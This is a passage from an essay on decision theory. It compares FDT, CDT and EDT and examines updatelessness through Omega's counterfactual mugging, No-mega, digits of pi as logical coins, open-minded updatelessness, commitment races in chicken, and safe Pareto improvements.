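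*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021), written to refute MacAskill's critique, and *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) both defend FDT and discuss Bomb. The 2025 essay stresses that the predictor and the agent both depend on the agent's decision procedure, much as a calculator and someone predicting its answer to 34 + 42 both depend on the rules of addition. It argues that, given this assumption, the answer to Newcomb's problem must be to take one box. The assumption also explains why FDT recommends Left in Bomb, but a critic can accept it and still say that the agent shouldn't take a box she can see will kill her.

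Intuitions about this case may be unreliable because it is so strange. An error with odds of one in a trillion trillion has occurred if the agent takes Left, but not if she takes Right. Schmied remarks that a real person in her position should seriously wonder whether she had gone mad. But the objection doesn't depend on such extreme odds. Under FDT, Yudkowsky and Soares's victim of mistaken blackmail should also lose the million, and the error rate in that case is 0.09%.

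### When Omega asks after heads as well

A variant called the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma is meant to show that an agent who considers only what is still possible can do worse by her own standards. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a coin, tells her the result, and asks her for $100 either way. It then gives her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid after the other result.

| Her policy | Result after heads | Result after tails |
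|---|---|---|
| Pay after either result | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only after heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only after tails | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Refuse after either result | $0 | $0 |

Suppose the coin lands heads. If she treats what she would have done after tails as fixed, refusing leaves her $100 better off whether or not she would have paid then. After tails she can reason the same way. However the coin lands, an agent who always reasons like this gets nothing, while one who compares policies pays and gets $9,900. The second agent is richer in the branch she is actually in, so this result doesn't rely on averaging over heads and tails, or on caring about anyone in a branch that didn't happen.

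But an agent may be able to see this without comparing policies. If she knows that she would reason the same way after either result, paying after heads is excellent evidence that she would have paid after tails. An EDT agent uses this evidence even after she has updated on the toss. Let r be the probability that her two answers match, and suppose r is the same whether she pays or refuses.

Pay: r × $10,000 − $100

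Refuse: (1 − r) × $10,000

Paying is better when r is above 0.505. An agent who updates but accounts for logical dependence also pays, for much the same reason that she cooperates with an exact copy of herself. Her reasoning is the same whether Omega's message reads "heads" or "tails". Only a CDT agent refuses, because she holds Omega's forecast fixed.

One attempted repair has Omega ask for $100 after heads and $200 after tails. Someone who would pay $100 might not pay $200, so her answer to one request no longer guarantees her answer to the other. An agent who would pay in either case still nets $9,900 after heads and $9,800 after tails. But the repair changes little for an EDT agent. After tails, she now needs r to be above 0.51 instead of 0.505 to pay, and it is hard to see why someone offered $10,000 would reason so differently about $100 and $200.

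To work, a repair would have to remove the evidence altogether. Suppose she already knows how she would have answered after the other result. If she knows she would have paid, she gets $10,000 by refusing and $9,900 by paying. If she knows she would have refused, she gets nothing by refusing and loses $100 by paying. An EDT agent refuses in either case, and if she has this knowledge in both branches, she ends up with nothing. Only an agent who chooses a whole policy, and takes into account how Omega's forecast depends on it, still gets the $9,900.

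The example therefore counts against CDT, and against a version of EDT whose agent knows too much about herself. It doesn't show that anyone should pay in Nesov's counterfactual mugging. In the example, an agent can pay purely for the $10,000 that Omega is about to give her, but in the counterfactual mugging Omega gives her nothing after tails.

### Who receives the benefit

Demski calls updatelessness "all-upside" when following the best policy benefits the agent who is now choosing, and "mixed-upside" when it benefits her only in a branch she knows isn't hers. The table shows what she has received, or is about to receive, because she is someone who follows the policy, and what she gives up by acting.

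| What the agent does | What her policy brings her in this branch | What the act costs her |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one opaque box | $1,000,000, with 99% probability | $1,000 |
| Takes only the full transparent box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Pays the driver in the city | Her life, worth $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Pays in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma | $10,000 | $100 |
| Pays Omega after tails | Nothing | $100 |
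| Hides a low card from a good reasoner | Nothing | 25 cents |
| Refuses after a blackmail letter arrives by mistake | Nothing | $999,000 |
| Takes Left in Bomb | Nothing | Her life, less $100 |

The argument from precommitment is much more convincing for the first four rows. A hitchhiker who pays the driver has already benefited from being predictable. A classical agent will answer that the rescue is in the past, so she could now keep both her life and her $1,000. But if the driver is reliable, hardly anyone who would refuse to pay gets a ride, so nearly everyone who reaches the cash machine pays. By paying, she acts as the driver predicted.

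In the other four rows, the agent cannot say this. Her reason to act has to be that the policy would have helped her in circumstances that didn't arise, which requires the further premise that she should give weight to possibilities she has ruled out. She may accept that premise out of something like reciprocity, reasoning that the coin could as easily have landed the other way and that she would then have depended on her willingness to pay. If she cares only about what happens in her own branch, she has no reason to accept it, and premises 1 and 2 don't give her one. Gauthier's test divides the cases in the same way for plans that an agent has actually made, since by that test she should pay the driver and refuse Omega.

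### Which act is best, and which commitment

Schmied proposes to end the dispute by treating the two camps as working on different subjects. Decision theory is about which act is rational now, while what Schmied calls commitment theory is about "how, precisely, we should force our future selves to be irrational". On this reading, FDT is a good theory of commitment that its inventors mistook for a theory of rational action.

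Schmied's central idea is a "great commitment", made today, to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. Schmied thinks everyone should make it as soon as possible, because it covers problems that nobody has foreseen. A person who has made it pays the driver, thinking that paying is strictly irrational but is how she now acts. She also takes Left in Bomb. Schmied doesn't claim that this stops being counterintuitive, and says that whether a real person could go through with it is an empirical question.

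The philosopher Kenny Easwaran holds a similar view in a comment on Schmied's essay. He thinks CDT is right about acts and FDT is right about algorithms for making decisions, and that Newcomb's problem shows the best algorithm doesn't always produce the best act. He compares this to the conflict between judging single acts by their consequences and judging rules by theirs.

MacAskill had already suggested in 2019 that FDT was "not playing the same game" as CDT and EDT. A chess player wins by checkmate, but she plays better if she follows rules of thumb about openings and the value of pieces. Similarly, a theory of which acts are right needn't be a good procedure for choosing them. MacAskill prefers what he calls global CDT, which evaluates acts, characters and rules separately, each by its own effects. Under global CDT, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even if one should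 be a person who cooperates, for instance because other people can tell what one is like. MacAskill doesn't want to call this rational irrationality, because "irrational" describes the act of cooperating and "rational" describes the disposition to cooperate.

Schmied's proposal has the advantage of not needing premise 2. An agent can make a real commitment now, so she doesn't have to honour one she never made. But the great commitment is a form of resolve, and no penalty or outside party enforces it. Schmied compares it to telling oneself at night to get up early, which can be enough to get one out of bed. Like any resolve, it helps a classical agent only if she can no longer do otherwise when the time comes.

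The commitment also has a deadline, like the edit that turns a CDT program into Son of CDT. Schmied thinks this hardly matters for human beings, because nobody has been predicting their earlier selves in enough detail. It matters a good deal for a program if a blackmailer has its original code.

Defenders of FDT can reject the division between judging acts and judging dispositions, because it assumes without argument that CDT is right about which act is best. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) insists that decision theories are about which decisions are wise, not which dispositions are desirable. A commenter on the essay objects that this wins the argument by definition. Yudkowsky and Soares want to reserve the word "rational" for ways of deciding that the best theory endorses, so for them there is no further sense in which paying the driver is irrational.

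They also argue that CDT evaluates single acts badly. In their version of Death in Damascus, Death predicts perfectly and the man values his survival at $1,000,000. For $1, he can buy a truly random coin that Death can't predict, which would give him a 50% chance of living. But CDT treats Death's location as independent of his choice. If he gives probability q to Death being in Damascus, his chance of survival under CDT is the larger of q and 1 − q, which is always at least half. The coin therefore seems worthless to him, so he doesn't buy it and dies, even though he knew that Death would be wherever he went.

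The prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy raises the same doubt. Someone who favours cooperating there can argue that it is the better act, because the two programs will certainly do the same thing. She needn't concede that it is a foolish act produced by a useful disposition. If she is right, CDT is wrong about the act itself, and evaluating acts separately from dispositions doesn't correct the error.

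Critics object that this treats people as if they could control mathematical facts and past events. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT has a similar difficulty. In a deterministic world, a CDT agent can physically perform only one act, yet she compares it with others she imagines performing. They conclude that any objection to controlling the output of one's decision function applies equally to controlling one's physical acts. Schmied offers commitment theory as a way for both sides to agree on what to do, but doesn't personally prefer it and thinks it ultimately fails because nobody can avoid these metaphysical questions.

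Much of this disagreement is about which acts to call "rational". Both camps can agree that it is good to be someone who pays the driver, and that anyone who can commit to paying in advance should do so. But the agent in Nesov's story still has to decide whether to pay the $100. If she had never considered such problems before Omega spoke to her, she hasn't made the great commitment, and making it after tails would be like signing the notary's contract on Wednesday. Commitment theory therefore gives her no reason to pay. She has a reason only if paying is right in itself, judged by probabilities she no longer holds.

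## From which earlier standpoint should the policy be chosen?

An agent who pays Omega after tails judges the payment by probabilities from before the toss. But "before the toss" covers her whole life up to that moment, and her beliefs changed during that time. To act as if she had precommitted, she has to specify when she would have done so and what she would have known then. Woodford's central bank, which follows the rule it would have chosen long ago, faces the same problem.

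### A box with two predictors

A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagines a box that contains either Omega or No-mega, a predictor who pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. No-mega comes out with probability p. Otherwise Omega comes out, tosses its coin and offers the usual deal. Before opening the box, the agent should bind herself to pay Omega only if p is below 4,950/14,950, or about 0.331, where the expected gain from Omega, (1 − p) × $4,950, equals the expected loss from No-mega, p × $10,000.

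Another commenter in the thread gets 9/29, or about 0.310, by setting the prize at 10 and the payment at 1. The payment is then a tenth of the prize, compared with a hundredth in Nesov's $100 version. If both predictors offer a prize R and Omega asks for c, the threshold is (R − c)/(3R − c). It stays below one third even if Omega asks for almost nothing, because No-mega always rewards someone who would refuse, while Omega rewards a willing payer only after heads.

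Suppose p is 0.5, Omega comes out, and the coin lands tails. The agent could evaluate her policies from any of three moments.

| Moment | Pay after tails | Refuse after tails | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before she opens the box | $2,475 | $5,000 | Refuse |
| After Omega comes out, before the toss | $4,950 | $0 | Pay |
| After tails | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |

Her goals are the same at all three moments, but the best policy changes twice. She therefore can't follow the advice to do what she would have bound herself to do until she picks one of those moments.

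One reply in the thread says the answer depends on what No-mega forecasts. If No-mega predicts what she would do knowing that it exists, she can plan to refuse Omega in that case and collect the prize. If No-mega predicts what she would do had she never heard of it, she can't make her answer depend on No-mega, and a habit of paying Omega costs her the $10,000.

Some readers object to No-mega because one could just as easily invent a third predictor who gives $10,000 to people who would pay Omega. If an agent is equally likely to meet No-mega or this third predictor, their prizes cancel out, so only Omega's deal affects which policy is better, and she should pay. But this argument works only if she has reason to think the two are equally likely, and an agent who knew that No-megas were common couldn't use it.

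### Remembering Omega and forgetting the coin

People who favour paying usually choose the middle row of the table. They take into account that Omega has appeared and ignore only the result of the toss. An objector in the thread asks what justifies stopping there. If an updateless agent never updates, she should use the probabilities from before she opened the box, which include the chance of meeting No-mega. If she may use what she has learned since, she knows the coin landed tails and should keep her money.

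Nesov's agent was never in the middle row's state of mind, knowing the terms but not how the coin had landed, because she learned about Omega and the result together. She has to construct that state of mind by taking what she knows now and removing the result.

The reason to remove only that fact is that Omega's forecast connects what she does after tails with what she receives after heads. She would know that Omega had come and tossed a coin whichever way it landed, so the middle row contains everything she would know in both cases. From that standpoint, she would choose the same policy however the coin fell. But this argument assumes that only Omega responds to her policy. If No-mega might respond to it too, her policy also affects what she would get if she met No-mega, and in that case she wouldn't know that Omega had come out of the box. The shared standpoint then moves back to before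 she opened the box. How much she should set aside therefore depends on who might be predicting her, which she can only have learned from experience.

Alternatively, she could set aside everything and rely on a detailed enough policy. The policy could be to pay when Omega appears, but to refuse if she also has evidence that No-mega is around. With luck, the effects of predictors for whom she has no evidence would roughly cancel out.

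Abram Demski doubts that they would. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), on updateless decision theory (UDT), describes an agent whose earliest beliefs gave her a 50% chance of ending up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards greatly reward anyone whose policy is to act as an ordinary, updating agent would. Suppose they pay $20,000 for a policy of refusing Omega, and she is sure to meet Omega if she ends up on Earth. By her earliest probabilities, refusing is worth 0.5 × $20,000 = $10,000 and paying is worth 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475. She will therefore refuse Omega on Earth, even if she has lived there for decades and never met a lizard. If her initial probability of Lizard World had been only 1%, a reward above $490,050 would still have made her refuse.

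An agent that has to learn what kind of world it lives in must start with a wide range of possibilities, some of which will be as odd as this one. Demski concludes that the usual claim that updateless agents pay Omega assumes nothing else in their original beliefs interferes.

Demski also describes an Omega that returns every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have brought the agent $10,000 every week for as long as she would have kept paying after tails. By her original probabilities, each week's payment is as good a deal as the last, so an updateless agent pays forever. By the hundredth week she has paid $10,000 over a toss whose result she has known for nearly two years. Demski suspects that many readers who would happily pay once will feel foolish by then.

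One remedy is for the agent to take every fact into account eventually. She would pay for some time, then start treating the coin as having landed tails and stop paying. Demski offers this as an illustration, without claiming that every rational agent must behave this way, and has an imaginary critic object to it. If Omega foresees that she will stop in week 100, the prizes after heads will stop then too, and by her original probabilities each later week costs her an expected $4,950. Before the toss, she would therefore want to edit herself so that she never stopped.

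Demski answers that this is a good reason only if her original probabilities were good ones. Suppose some programmers can't tell which of two sets of probabilities better represents their own beliefs, but a machine they are building will be able to. They would want it to find out and use the right one rather than give both equal weight forever. Demski thinks people are in a similar position, since they are still working out which starting beliefs they endorse. A further answer was that nobody had proved that updateless agents would choose not to modify themselves. The 2025 proofs by Demski and colleagues weaken that answer, but they leave open whether an agent should stay committed to its starting beliefs.

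### When the coin is a digit of pi

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaces the coin with the 10,000th digit of pi. If the digit is even, Omega asks for $100. If it is odd, Omega gives $10,000 to an agent who would have paid had it been even. Someone who hasn't worked out the digit can reasonably give each answer a probability of one half, so a policy of paying looks worth $4,950, as it did with the coin. But if the digit is even, a world where it is odd is logically impossible, whereas the coin could have landed the other way.

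The agent may also be able to calculate the digit herself. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), a post on a problem of Wei Dai's, describes someone who has to write a program before she can calculate the digit. The program will be able to calculate it by the time Omega makes the offer. If she thinks even and odd are equally likely, she will want the program to pay even when it has a proof that the digit is even.

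*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, a 2013 post about a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the conflict. An agent too weak to calculate the digit should pay, while an agent that finds the digit as obvious as 1 = 1 should apparently refuse. But if the weak agent programs the strong one, it will program it to pay.

Ignoring the digit helps the program only in Omega's deal, because there the prize depends on what the program would have done if the calculation had come out the other way. If someone instead offers it an even-money bet on whether the digit is even, it should calculate the answer and win.

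It is hard to say how much of its mathematical knowledge the agent should set aside. A commenter on the 2012 post points out that if the "coin" were a question as simple as whether 1 equals 1, no agent would have bound itself to pay, because it would have worked out the answer beforehand. This suggests that the agent should set aside only the mathematics it hadn't yet worked out at its last chance to bind itself. But then two programs that now know the same mathematics might act differently because one's programmer had looked up the digit a day earlier. Going further back doesn't remove the difficulty either, since an agent that set aside all its mathematics couldn't calculate that paying is worth $4,950.

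When the digit is odd, Omega has to forecast what she would do if it were even. Suppose it does this by imagining that it tells her the digit is even and asks for $100. She can check the claim, so she can adopt a policy of paying if it is false and refusing if it is true. When the digit is odd, the imagined agent sees that the claim is false and pays, so the real one receives $10,000. When the digit is even, she refuses and loses nothing. This policy is worth $5,000 in expectation, slightly more than paying whenever she is asked. To prevent it, Omega would have to imagine her calculation coming out wrong while the rest of her reasoning stayed intact, and nobody has a principled method for separating the two. This is a form of the difficulty, for theories of logical dependence, of determining what would follow if an algorithm had given a different answer.

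### Possibilities nobody had thought of

Even an agent who knew which facts to set aside might find that her earlier self had never considered her situation. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, say that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation. An agent that is part of the world is smaller than the world, so it can't hold a complete list of possibilities and will sometimes think of a new one.

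Thinking of a new possibility differs from learning that a familiar one is true. An agent who sees the coin land tails rules out heads, which she had already considered, but when she first imagines that No-mega might exist, she adds a possibility to which she had assigned no probability. According to Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, philosophers have a well-developed account of how to respond to new evidence but no satisfactory one for new possibilities. One popular rule keeps the ratios between the old probabilities fixed, so someone who thought rain twice as likely as snow should still think so after remembering that it might hail. The rule doesn't determine how likely she should think hail is, and critics object that the new possibility may itself be evidence about the old ones.

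In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin propose that an updateless agent should revise her starting probabilities whenever this happens. They illustrate the idea with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight towards each other and each can swerve or dare the other to swerve. Alice's opponent perfectly predicts her policy, then moves first. A normal opponent swerves if he predicts that she will dare regardless of what he does, and otherwise dares. A "crazy" opponent always dares. Here is what Alice gets from each policy for the case where she sees him dare.

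| Alice's policy if he dares | Normal opponent | Crazy opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0 | −10 |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 |

If she assigns probability c to the opponent being crazy, daring is worth −10c and swerving is worth −1. She should plan to dare if c is below one in ten and to swerve otherwise.

Suppose Alice has never considered that an opponent might be crazy. She plans to dare, confident that her opponent will foresee this and swerve, but he dares. She then realizes that he may be crazy. A "closed-minded" Alice sticks to her plan, and if he is crazy, they crash. An "open-minded" Alice asks what probability she should have assigned to crazy opponents at the start, and follows the policy that would have been best given that probability. If her answer is one half, daring would have had an expected payoff of −5, so she swerves and gets −1.

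A normal opponent can exploit this. He foresees that daring will make her think of crazy opponents and swerve, so he dares and she loses 1. Against a closed-minded Alice he would have swerved, and she would have lost nothing. Macé and colleagues show that in general no agent can guarantee both that it follows the policy that is best by its revised probabilities and that it is safe from this kind of exploitation. An agent could refuse to revise its plan whenever doing so would invite exploitation, but then Alice would drive into the crazy opponent. Macé and colleagues prefer the exploitable version. In a reply to a reader, they accept that an open-minded agent loses some value to exploiters, but say she still maximises the right kind of expected value.

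That seems right if the new possibility is serious and she has a sound way of judging how likely it was. It is less reassuring if an opponent can choose which possibilities to bring to her attention. A comment on Demski's essay explains that the original proposal also let an agent revise her probabilities after reflecting on how she ought to set them, even if she had thought of nothing new.

### Two drivers who both bound themselves first

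A driver who is certain to dare has an advantage, because a normal opponent gives way. Problems arise when both drivers realize this. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) describes agents who choose only by expected consequences and therefore try to bind themselves before others do. In a symmetrical game of chicken, the results might be as follows, with A's first in each pair.

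| | B swerves | B dares |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | −0.5, −0.5 | −1, 0 |
| A dares | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

If B learns that A has thrown away her steering wheel, he swerves, because −1 is better than −10. If he learns that A will swerve, he dares, because 0 is better than −0.5. A therefore wants to be bound to dare before she learns anything about B. Let q be the probability that B has already bound himself to dare regardless of her policy.

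Be bound to dare: −10q

Stay ready to give way: −1

Binding herself is better if q is below one in ten, the same threshold as Alice's. From A's standpoint, an opponent who has already bound himself is no different from a crazy one.

Suppose each driver thinks there is a 5% chance that the other is already bound. Both calculate that daring is worth −0.5 and giving way is worth −1, so both bind themselves to dare. They crash, and each gets −10. Either could have got −1 by swerving after seeing the other coming. Without a commitment device, a driver who followed CDT or EDT would swerve, but an updateless driver who had chosen the policy of daring whatever she saw would keep going, as though she had thrown away her steering wheel. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making a whole set of commitments at once.

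Logical dependence prevents the crash if the drivers are exact copies. A driver who knows that her copy will do whatever she does compares −10 if both go straight with −0.5 if both swerve, so she swerves. But agents who are not copies may start with different beliefs or reason differently, so neither can assume that the other will reach the same conclusion.

Kokotajlo stresses that an agent commits "first" if she makes up her mind before learning what the other will do, even if the other decides earlier in time. Merely thinking hard about the other can be a way of learning this. An agent who works out that her opponent will dare has a reason to give way, and an opponent who can foresee this has a reason to dare. Both agents are therefore under pressure to commit before they have thought much.

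A race can also go wrong when each party only means to protect itself. In Kokotajlo's example, two artificial agents each resolve to punish bullies, but one counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, these commitments lock them into war.

Suppose two parties have 100 units to divide, the second can use at most 50, and neither gets anything without an agreement. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, so it gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get (100 for the first and 50 for the second), so they receive about 67 and 33. If the first party has bound itself to accept no less than 67 and the second no less than 50, their demands add up to 117, so no division satisfies both. Each thinks the other is demanding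 more than its fair share.

### What learning costs and what it buys

Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) argues that these difficulties all come from one tradeoff. Learning more lets an agent act better in her own circumstances, but she may lose the advantage of having others adjust to her. If she refuses to learn, she keeps that advantage but can't correct the mistakes in her early beliefs.

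Soto argues that if an agent learns everything and then decides which facts to use, others can exploit that decision when it depends on what she has learned. If it doesn't, she is simply ignoring the facts. She can update on some facts and refuse to update on others, so there are many positions between a classical agent and a fully updateless one. But Soto knows of no general rule for choosing among them. Whether ignoring a fact benefits her depends on how the other agents reason, and they face the same choice.

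Soto therefore rejects the hope that very intelligent agents would avoid conflict just by being updateless. If they started with different beliefs, each could follow the policy it considered best and they could still crash. Soto expects that in complex environments updateless agents would probably do worse on average, because they would keep acting on poor early beliefs and would fail to coordinate more often. Soto does not dispute the case for paying Omega, and agrees that someone who has settled on a set of probabilities and wants the highest expected value by them should be updateless.

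One reply is that agents intelligent enough to cause serious harm would also be intelligent enough to foresee the crash. Soto mentions that Yudkowsky expects superintelligent agents to coordinate on outcomes that couldn't be improved for one without making another worse off. But Soto points out that the problem gets harder as agents become more intelligent, because their opponents also become harder to understand, so intelligence is a weaker reason than usual to expect success. Kokotajlo adds that the pressure to commit comes early, when an agent may not yet be wise enough to see what is wrong with its commitment.

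Ruinous threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, which is somewhat reassuring. Kokotajlo replies that people find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas a program can do so by changing its code, and others may be able to read that code and confirm the commitment. He once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad that the resolution hadn't actually bound him.

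*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an agent could resist pressure by not simulating the other party until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The author still thought the proposal might keep a small overlap between the two sides' demands from turning into a disaster, but no longer claimed it would end the race.

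Another idea is to delay when commitments become binding. Each driver would announce a move and could withdraw it during the delay on seeing that the other had also announced "dare". The drivers might then compete to withdraw last, so the procedure needs rules for that too. Both drivers also have to adopt the procedure before either throws away a steering wheel.

Parties could instead try to make a clash less harmful. A "safe Pareto improvement" changes how they bargain so that all of them do better than they would have without it, however the bargaining would have gone. For example, the drivers might arrange to lose 3 each in a collision instead of 10. Two drivers who would have crashed anyway then lose 7 less each. But if they take the smaller loss into account when choosing, daring becomes attractive whenever q is below one third, instead of one tenth, and they may collide more often.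 To be sure of gaining, they have to keep choosing as if they would still lose 10 in a crash. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, proposes to investigate what might shut agents out of such arrangements. An early commitment could shut a driver out if it left no way to accept the milder collision.
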